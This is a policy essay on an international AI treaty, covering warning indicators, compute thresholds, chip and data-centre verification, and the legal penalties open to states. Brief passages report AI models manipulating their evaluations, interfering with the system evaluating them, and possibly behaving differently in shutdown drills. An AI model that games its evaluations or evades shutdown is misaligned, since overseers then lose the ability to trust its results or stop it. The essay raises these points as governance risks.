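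The AI Security Institute, Britain's government body for testing advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but as of 5 December it does not appear to have done so. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) gives some idea of its approach. The institute wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, and it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Voluntary standards could still be useful to a treaty, because drafters can make an existing standard binding by referring to it in the text.

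Britain would have to close gaps at home before it could meet a strict version of its own compact. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of parliament, lists ten, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain also needs the support of the United States and China. The American government asked the G20 in September not to create anything new to govern AI, so Britain may have to keep the compact's wording loose to get an American signature.

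### Agreeing on warning signs instead of values

Shlomit Wagman, who in May proposed copying the global anti-money-laundering system, doubts that rivals need shared principles at all. In a September essay, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) expects no early agreement between the two countries on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But neither government would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe. Wagman wants them to agree in advance on early warning indicators, and on which steps in development to slow or pause when the indicators show that danger is outpacing safeguards.

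The suggested indicators are rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual jumps in computing use, and practices that leave humans less able to see what their systems are doing. *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a similar method for loss of control, based on how intelligence agencies look for early signs of a crisis.

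This approach could include China, which would be difficult under a treaty based on democracy and human rights. It also addresses a weakness in Wagman's earlier plan to judge states by real-world outcomes, because warning signs can appear before a catastrophe.

But "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" are as hard to prove as "safe" until someone attaches numbers to them, and the numbers depend on what is counted. For example, the share of AI research that AI does by itself could be measured in several ways. AI might write 95% of a company's code, design half of its experiments and make none of its decisions about what to build next. The company's government would want to report the figure for decisions, and a rival would want to use the figure for code. The trigger is even vaguer, because progress in capabilities and progress in safeguards have no common unit.

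Some of the warning signs may already have appeared. Wagman mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, and Burnham warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. Governments would have to set the thresholds above the level their companies have already reached, or else begin by slowing development. A country in the lead would want high thresholds, while one behind would want them low enough to stop the leader first. Developers would also have a reason to test their models carelessly, since they would find fewer warning signs, so the agreement would have to prescribe the tests as well as the results.

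### Turning "humans can step in" into a rule

The first British guardrail is an example of how much drafting a principle needs before it is specific enough to break. A treaty could rewrite the part about stepping in as a rule like the one below. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Possible wording | What a state could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Each party ensures that developers on its territory can halt every running copy of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including military models and models in internal use | Whether copies that other people have downloaded count |
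| Indicator | Time from the order to stop until the last copy stops, in unannounced drills | Whether programs that the model started on other computers count as copies |
| Threshold | Ten minutes; a developer fails if it misses the limit in two or more of 20 drills a year | Whether a model that helps run a hospital or a power grid needs longer |
| Evidence | Data-centre logs and a report by inspectors who watched the drills | Whether a network fault, or the inspectors themselves, caused the delay |
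| Finding | An expert panel confirms the failure; the state is in breach if it does not suspend the model within 72 hours | Who appoints the panel, and whether a partial suspension is enough |
| Consequence | Other parties stop selling the state AI chips until it suspends the model or the model passes 20 drills in a row | Whether the penalty is too harsh for a few minutes' delay |

The rule separates the company's failure from the state's breach. Treaties bind governments, and a government might not know that a company's off switch was unreliable. It can no longer plead ignorance once the panel has told it and 72 hours have passed.

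Twenty drills would not prove much, however. A model that failed to stop one time in ten would still pass about 39% of the time. Inspectors would need about 300 drills without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a hundred orders. Even this assumes the model behaves the same in a drill as in an emergency, which is doubtful if models can recognise and manipulate their tests.

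Downloaded copies are probably the hardest point to settle, because the developer cannot halt them. If the rule covers them, it bans the open release of any model above the threshold, and open models are a large part of what China offers developing countries. If it exempts them, a developer could escape the rule by publishing its model. China might sign the principle, since its president has called for AI to stay under human control, but still refuse the rule.

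The rule also covers less than the principle. Passing the drills would show that operators can stop a model, but not that they would notice when they should. The condition that "people can tell when it is going wrong" would need its own indicator, which would be harder to measure than the time operators take to stop a model. A treaty could keep the broad principle to guide interpretation and attach penalties only to the narrow rule. Other states could then do little more than complain about a state that met the rule but violated the principle.

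### Why a compute threshold ages

The example applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that better algorithms would immediately start to make obsolete. If developers get *r* times as much out of each operation every year, then after *t* years a training run of *C* FLOP achieves what took *C* × *rᵗ* FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues put *r* at about three in 2025. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, achieves after two years what once took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

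The rate is uncertain, and it could rise if AI systems take over more of the research. The table shows what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would equal, in FLOP at the starting level of efficiency, under three rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
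| Fivefold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |

Treaties move slowly by comparison. The Council of Europe's convention opened for signature in September 2024, 27 months ago, and is still not in force. If it had contained a compute limit, then at the threefold annual rate a run just under that limit would now achieve what took about 12 times as much computation when the convention opened. Regular reviews would help once a treaty was in force. The limit would loosen threefold between annual reviews, but by only about 20% between reviews held every two months.

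### Ways to keep the number current

Amending the main text is the slowest method. Under the Council of Europe's convention, an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so a single government can block it. A protocol, a separate treaty attached to the convention, avoids that veto, and the convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. It suits a new subject, such as a first set of rules for frontier models, better than a number that needs changing every year.

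Drafters can instead put the number in an annex that has a quicker amendment procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists its controlled chemicals this way. If its executive council recommends a change to the list, the change is approved for every party unless one objects within 90 days, in which case all the parties decide together. Even this can be slow when the subject is sensitive. The nerve agent attack in Salisbury took place in March 2018, but the addition of Novichok agents to the list did not take effect until June 2020.

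The Montreal Protocol on ozone has different rules for tightening existing limits and for adding new ones. A two-thirds majority, with enough support from both developed and developing countries, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already covered by the treaty, and the decision binds everyone. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority lower the compute threshold but require ratification to limit something new, such as the computing power used to run models.

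A technical body with the power to change limits, like the one in MIRI's draft, would be faster still. But its officials could shut down a large part of a country's AI industry by changing one number. The United States and China might tolerate that power only if the treaty set a range for the limits in advance, or let them overrule the body afterwards.

An annex could also make the reduction automatic, for example by cutting the threshold to a third of its previous level each year unless the parties voted to stop. If governments could not agree, the limit would then become stricter instead of weaker. But a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which a dozen H100 chips could reach in a month. Long before then, the parties would probably need a rule based on what a model can do.

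## Whether a violation would be detected in time

Sanctions can deter a government from exceeding a compute threshold only if other states are likely to discover the breach, trace it to that government and prove it before that government benefits from it. Some agreements provide no way to do this. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). For now, neither could show that the other had broken the agreement.

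Late detection does more damage with AI than with most weapons, because a state can destroy forbidden missiles in front of inspectors but cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a trained model. Sanctions could punish the breach afterwards but not reliably undo it.

### What each kind of check can find

Two surveys cover most of the methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six "layers" of verification. One is built into AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues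 think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat undetected. The table combines the two surveys.

| Method | What it can reveal | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip registry | Chips missing from their declared owner or site | Companies disclose how many chips they have and where | Under a year |
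| Inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Foreign inspectors enter data centres; cameras may run continuously | Under a year for visits, under two for continuous monitoring |
| Location checks on chips | A chip's rough position, from how fast it answers distant servers | No visits, but chips must be online and resist tampering | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident seals and enclosures | Interference with a chip or its monitor | Brief physical access to install them | 1–5 years |
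| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a site's activity matches its operator's declaration | Outside devices handle confidential data | In development |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and secret projects | Needs no consent, but amounts to spying | Exists; effectiveness unclear |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach that staff know about | Staff must be free to talk to inspectors | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |

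Scher and Thiergart warn that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first, but think that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, similarly concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware and others only after major investment.

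Counting chips shows where they are, but not what they are used for. To check their use, an operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the logged jobs account for that computing time. Inspectors would then add up the unexplained hours and work out whether they were enough for a banned run. Rerunning a job requires its code, though, and Scher and Thiergart think governments might come to guard such code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

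Another approach, which needs no code, is for inspectors to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the flow of data between groups. This would hinder the training of large models, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but would still let them answer text questions, which does not. Slightly modified networking equipment would probably be enough, with cameras and visits to confirm that nobody had changed it. The restriction could also block legal uses that need to move more data between chips, such as generating video.

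Governments that need to start verification quickly could use human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and read their messages, work logs and code. The essay argues that companies would lose little, because rival governments can already steal much of this information. But companies can make theft harder by improving their security, an option they would not have against inspectors whom a treaty required them to admit. The country with the better training methods would also reveal more, which gives the United States a reason to refuse.

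Less intrusive tools have reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own trial of network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support developing such tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, says the methods still "vary in maturity".

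### How long a banned run takes

The time available to inspectors depends on how many chips a project uses. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, takes about 29,000 chip-days:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 29,000

A thousand chips would finish in 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most MIRI would leave unmonitored, would take about five years, or about two years at the faster low-precision setting MIRI assumes.

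The largest sites now have far more computing power than in this example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, up from 100,000 at the leading sites in mid-2024. If every chip could work on one run at the same efficiency, Colossus 2 would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in half an hour. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* page projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site in late 2028, which would cut the time to about eight minutes.

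*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily outsiders could find sites of different sizes. The table lists its findings alongside the time each site would need.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
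| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | A site that is difficult to conceal |

Sites with between 1,000 and 10,000 chips are probably the hardest to police, because they need at most a month to finish a banned run and can look like ordinary buildings. Smaller projects take long enough to give inspectors plenty of time, but leave them almost nothing to look for. Very large sites are easy to find, but could finish a banned run before anyone investigated.

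There is little evidence on how small a data centre must be to escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten rely largely on one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

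A higher threshold would make the search much easier. Two 2025 proposals, by Anthony Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching that limit would take about eight years at a site with 10,000 H100s and nine and a half months at one with 100,000, so a violator who wanted to finish quickly would need a building that satellites can identify. But this limit would also allow a thousand times as much computation as MIRI's. Easier enforcement is not a sufficient reason to accept it if models become dangerous well below 10²⁷ FLOP.

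For a low threshold, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the production line to a registered data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about a thousand times as many as a month-long training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need, though nobody knows how many are in the same place.

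Registered sites need close monitoring too. Ten thousand H100s provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of that time to rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for about 99%.

### How much warning construction gives

Building a large data centre takes much longer than training a model in it. The biggest American sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's hub. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between the completion of a roof and the start of operations, so an observer who noticed only the finished building would still have about five months' warning.

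That warning time may shrink as companies build faster. Amazon's cloud division now expects to open a new data-centre room in about a year, down from about 30 months (EconoTimes, *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*). Monitors also have more to watch. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October, with several hundred sites at an advanced stage (*Datacenters 2027*).

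Satellite images show buildings, power equipment and cooling, but not the chips inside, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges. They also do not show who is using the chips, and rental deals between AI companies and data-centre owners are sometimes secret, according to Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If a Chinese developer rented American-owned chips in Malaysia for an illegal run, each of the three governments could blame another. A treaty could settle this in advance by making each state responsible for every chip on its territory.

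A state that already has a large data centre can break the rules without building anything. It can switch its chips from serving customers to training, and the building will look the same from above. MIRI's challenge procedure would be too slow to catch this, since its deadlines could give a suspected state six days or more before it has to admit inspectors. A site with 10,000 chips would finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so only monitors already inside the building could raise the alarm in time.

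However, one such run would not produce a superintelligence, since existing models such as DeepSeek-V3 already exceed that size. A serious secret project would probably need many runs and a large staff over months or years, giving whistleblowers and spies more opportunities to expose it. If the chance of exposure were 10% each month, it would reach 72% after a year and 92% after two. These odds would fall if better algorithms shortened the project or AI systems replaced most of the staff.

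### Who would judge the evidence

An alarm may be false, especially when nearly everyone complies. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, with a test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. The test would flag about ten honest sites and probably the guilty one, so a flagged site would have only about an 8% chance of being guilty. If two independent tests of this quality both had to flag a site, that chance would rise to 89%, although the pair would catch only 81% of violators. This is a good reason to use several of Baker and colleagues' layers, provided that the same fault cannot set off more than one of them.

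A single alarm should therefore justify an inspection but not a trade embargo. A treaty could set a low standard of proof for sending inspectors and a higher one for sanctions. The standard for force should be higher still, since an air strike cannot be undone if the evidence turns out to be wrong. MIRI's draft requires only "credible evidence" for an attack.

The treaty also has to say who applies these standards. Inspectors are best placed to establish the facts, for example that 4,000 chips are missing. A panel on which the accused state has no vote could then decide the legal question of whether those facts amount to a breach, before governments choose a penalty. MIRI's council would not qualify, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A published inspection report would at least let other states judge the evidence.

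Much of the best evidence of a hidden project would come from spies, intercepted messages or military satellites. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such intelligence harder to verify. A government that shares the raw material may expose an agent or reveal how much detail its satellites can capture. If it shares only its conclusions, other states have to take its word, and many remember the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

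Governments can partly avoid this problem by using intelligence only to tell inspectors where to look. The inspectors' own findings would then be the evidence, and the source could stay secret. Commercial satellite images can also help, because any government can buy and examine them. According to Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), these images are already a key source for checking compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and help inspectors plan their visits.

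A state suspected of a violation might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors may, or make it a breach in its own right. Refusal is much easier to prove than what the chips in a data centre were doing. But the data centre also holds commercial and military secrets, and a rival might demand entry to learn them even if it suspected nothing. The treaty would have to limit how often a state could demand an inspection and what inspectors could take away.

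## Which penalties international law allows

Once inspectors have established a breach, other governments need a penalty they can lawfully impose. The mildest penalties need no special justification because they break no obligation. For example, a government can stop aid it gives voluntarily or recall its ambassador. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, counts various kinds of embargo as examples. Harsher penalties often break one of the many promises governments have made each other about trade, aviation and investment, and those that do need a legal ground.

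### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties suspend all or part of a treaty after a material breach, if they all agree. They could stop sending chips and training to the violator but keep a cap on AI training in force, since suspending the cap would free every law-abiding state to exceed it. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator without the others' agreement. If the treaty were only between the United States and China, either could suspend or end it after a material breach by the other.

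Suspending the treaty can be slow, because a state must notify the others in writing and normally give them at least three months to object. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips could complete about 30 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. The Vienna Convention allows less notice in cases of special urgency, and the injured states would surely invoke that exception. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

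### Countermeasures

A countermeasure lets a state break one of its own obligations to make another state stop a breach. The rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles that is not a treaty but that courts often cite as evidence of customary law. The response doesn't have to be in kind, so a state injured by an illegal training run could, for example, freeze the violator's assets or suspend its airlines' landing rights, even if it had promised not to.

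Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the violator to comply, then announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement if it must act urgently, for instance to freeze bank deposits before the violator withdraws them. If the breach has stopped and the case is before a court that can bind both sides, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures. It may never use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the inviolability of diplomats and embassies.

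Countermeasures may incidentally hurt companies in other countries, but they do not excuse breaking an obligation to a third state. If the United States cut off a data centre in Malaysia to punish China, Malaysia could still hold the United States to any agreement between them. A state that acts on its own judgment also bears the risk of being wrong. If it freezes assets over a suspected training run that turns out to have been legal, it has itself broken the law. This is another reason not to impose penalties based on a single alarm.

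The response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", given the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The International Law Commission illustrates this with two disputes. In one, France refused to let the airline Pan Am switch to a different-sized plane in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted this in 1978, although it cost the French more, because a principle of American aviation policy was at stake. In the other, Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that this went too far because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

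This limit may conflict with what deterrence requires. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, wants states to agree publicly to punish a defector by more than would be proportionate to the advantage it gained. A larger penalty makes sense because a defector may escape detection. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than twice its gain to deter it. But the legal test compares the response with the injury, not with the violator's gain, and countermeasures may not be used as punishment. A training run that harmed nobody might therefore justify little response, however profitable it was, while one that endangered everyone could justify a severe response. States that want Manheim's penalties would have to put them in the treaty.

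Countermeasures must end once the violator has stopped the breach and made reparation. After an illegal training run, reparation would presumably include deleting the model, which nobody can verify. The injured states could keep their countermeasures for years while the violator insisted it had complied. A treaty could avoid this by specifying a form of reparation that inspectors can check, such as handing over the chips used.

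It is also unclear whether every party may take countermeasures. A state counts as injured if a breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the other parties. Breaking a training cap probably meets the second test, since each state holds back only because the others do. But if a government fails to give its own citizens a way to complain about AI, there might be no injured state. The International Law Commission left open whether uninjured states could take countermeasures against such a breach, and called the practice "embryonic". One of its examples was the trade ban that the United States imposed on Uganda in 1978 over Idi Amin's killing of Ugandans. The practice has grown since then. In 2022, many governments that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves, although Russia and China reject sanctions that the Security Council has not authorized.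 An AI treaty could settle this by giving every party the right to take countermeasures.

### Penalties in the treaty's own text

A party that breaks a treaty has already consented to any penalties the treaty specifies. The treaty's terms override the general rules on countermeasures, so they can make penalties harsher, require a panel's approval first, or rule out countermeasures.

States can agree by treaty to let a court fine them, as the European Union's members have. In 2021 the EU's top court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary body for judges that the court had told it to suspend. Poland didn't pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds that Poland was due to receive. An AI treaty with a large enough benefit-sharing fund could collect fines the same way, though only from states that receive money from it.

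A treaty that authorised aggression would be void, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, a rule that no agreement can override. It is less clear whether a strike counts as aggression if the target agreed to it in a treaty years earlier. A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, and African Union members have accepted that the Union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union has never used this power, and a government under attack would say that it had withdrawn its consent. The same legal uncertainty applies to the Protective Actions in the draft by Scher and colleagues when the target is a party.

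### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council can impose penalties on any UN member, whatever treaties that state has signed. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order an embargo or authorise force. Its orders override any conflicting trade agreement.

The Council could also make general rules about AI. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could pass a similar resolution requiring every state to license large training runs, and it would not have to wait for states to ratify a treaty.

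But such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member accused of breaking an AI treaty could vote on its own case, because the Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain only from certain votes on settling it peacefully, not from votes on sanctions. The Council therefore cannot punish the United States or China against its will, and either could block sanctions on an ally. Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

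The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around this problem with a snapback rule, under which suspended sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but could not veto the return of sanctions. To copy this for AI, the Council would have to adopt sanctions in advance and suspend them. The United States and China might agree to this for other countries, but are unlikely to accept it for themselves.

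### What states may do to a non-party

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot bind a non-party without its consent. A non-party takes on a treaty duty only if it expressly accepts that duty in writing. If it has not done so, training a model above the treaty's limit does not breach the treaty, and the parties cannot take countermeasures against it for that alone.

Parties to the treaty can still refuse aid, visas and, unless they have promised otherwise, chips to a state that has not joined. They can also sell chips on condition that the buyer's government accepts the treaty's limits and inspections in writing. A non-party that needed the chips could then be bound by much of the treaty without joining it.

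Non-parties also have duties under customary law. A state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. A government that ignored warnings about a dangerous AI system might be responsible in the same way if the system caused serious damage abroad. The injured state could then take countermeasures. But states have not agreed on what reasonable care means for a frontier AI developer. A widely ratified treaty could help supply a standard, even for states that had not joined.

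### Chip bans and world trade rules

Refusing to sell chips to a state may break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, because members have agreed not to ban exports to one another or single out one member for worse treatment. The WTO has 166 members, including the United States, China and Taiwan. North Korea and Iran are not members, so these rules do not protect them.

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a few listed situations. These include trade in weapons or in goods meant to supply a military establishment, and war or "other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers sanctions that the Security Council has ordered. The agreement on services, which would include cloud computing, has a similar exception.

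The United States maintains that each government decides whether the security exception applies to it, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, but only after checking for itself that an emergency existed. In December 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency. China filed a complaint against American chip controls the same month, and the United States replied that the WTO could not review questions of national security.

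A ban on selling chips to a foreign army would easily fit the exception. A ban on selling them to a civilian laboratory in peacetime would fit only if a panel accepted that the laboratory's project had created an international emergency. A treaty in which many governments had declared superintelligence a danger to everyone would be useful evidence of that. The argument would be much weaker if those governments banned sales to one rival but kept selling to other non-parties.

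The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose would be harder to defend as security measures, because they would keep out even safe goods that a company had designed with an uncertified state's AI models. The GATT's exceptions for health and conservation might be a better basis. In 2001 the WTO's appeal judges let the United States keep out shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. By then, the United States had made its rule more flexible and tried in good faith to negotiate an agreement. Supporters of certification could also ask for a waiver, which normally needs the votes of three-quarters of WTO members. The WTO granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants ban trade in rough diamonds with non-participants.

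Governments could not safely rely on the law of countermeasures instead. A WTO member needs the organization's approval before it retaliates for a breach of WTO rules, and in 2006 the appeal judges refused to let Mexico justify a tax on soft drinks as a response to an American breach of a different trade treaty. But WTO rulings have been easier to evade since December 2019, when the appeals body stopped hearing cases because it no longer had enough judges. A government that loses can still appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did with the steel ruling.

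### Whether self-defence covers an AI project

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force, whatever weapon a state uses. The two exceptions, set out in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021), are self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, though others insist that a state must wait until the attack occurs. In either case the force must be necessary, meaning that peaceful means would fail, and proportionate to the attack. Few governments accept preventive force against a danger that might develop later.

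The web draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies stretches Article 51 to cover pre-emptive strikes because of the scale and speed of the threat. The best argument for this is that a threat should count as imminent when a state has its last chance to defend itself. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, a government that waited for an attack would act too late. The last chance might come during the final training run, or even before it begins.

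Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the rules on military force concentrate on how wars begin and how states fight them, and neglect the peacetime development of technologies such as AI. This gap is a reason to write rules for development, and Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*. The ban on force still applies despite the gap in the rules on development.

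The main objection is that training a model is not an armed attack. A developer that loses control of its system may have meant no harm. The Chernobyl disaster spread radiation across Europe, but no government treated it as a Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines how intention and causation affect whether a state has used force. If an accident caused by AI did not count as force, it could not be an armed attack, and a government could not claim self-defence against the mere risk of such an accident.

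It is also hard to show that a training run poses an imminent threat, since developers have passed MIRI's proposed limit many times without causing a catastrophe. If every run above the limit justified force, governments could lawfully bomb many ordinary AI companies. States have resisted earlier attempts to broaden self-defence. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that it was preventing an atomic bomb, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

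Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that force under a treaty would differ from random violence because it would be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". But predictability would not make a strike legal. The UN Charter bans threatening unlawful force as well as using it, so publishing a threat against non-parties could itself violate the Charter.

The legal position would be different if an AI system were already attacking people, which is closer to the "rogue AI" that Future of Citizenship asks about in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* The victim could then point to actual damage. If the computers running the system were in a country that had not ordered the attack, the victim might argue that that country's government was unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States used that argument for its strikes on the Islamic State in Syria in 2014, but many governments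 reject it.

Cyber sabotage may let states interfere with AI development without bombs. Most lawyers would treat an operation that physically wrecked a data centre as a use of force, but one that only paused a training run might not count as force. Such a pause could qualify as a countermeasure against a party in breach if it were proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, but not against a non-party that had broken no other obligation. Martynova (2025), in *Article 51 and cyberspace*, describes how cyber operations have made even the existing law of self-defence difficult to apply.

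A government could also plead necessity, which excuses an illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The target need not have done anything wrong, so a government could use the plea even against a state that never joined the treaty. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker outside its territorial waters, to burn oil that threatened its coast, and no state protested. But the ship was an abandoned wreck at sea, and necessity cannot excuse aggression against another country. Necessity would be a better defence for an emergency chip embargo than for an air strike.

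Governments sometimes use force regardless of these rules. After the 2026 strikes on Iran, the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accused the United States of treating the ban on force as optional. In March 2026, Iranian drones reportedly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). Because those attacks happened during a war, they do little to support a right to strike data centres in peacetime. Legality would still affect what happened after a strike on an AI project. If the strike was unlawful and amounted to an armed attack, the targeted state could lawfully defend itself with its allies' help and demand compensation.

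| Penalty | Legal basis | Possible target | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending voluntary aid or diplomatic contact | Retorsion | Any state | Little effect on a state that needs neither |
| Suspending treaty benefits | Vienna Convention, Article 60 | A party in material breach | Other parties must agree unanimously, unless the breach specially affects the state that acts |
| Freezing assets or suspending other agreements | Countermeasures | A state that has broken an obligation | Proof of the breach; proportionality |
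| Fines, lost votes or other agreed penalties | The AI treaty itself | Parties | States must accept the penalties before they join |
| A binding embargo | UN Charter, Chapter VII | Any UN member | The veto |
| Bans on chip exports or AI imports | GATT exceptions or a WTO waiver | WTO members, whether or not they joined the AI treaty | Showing an emergency, or winning three-quarters of members' votes for a waiver |
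| A military strike on an AI project | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation | A state responsible for an actual or imminent armed attack; any state the Council names | Training a model is not an armed attack; the veto |

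## Whether sanctions and blacklists change what states do

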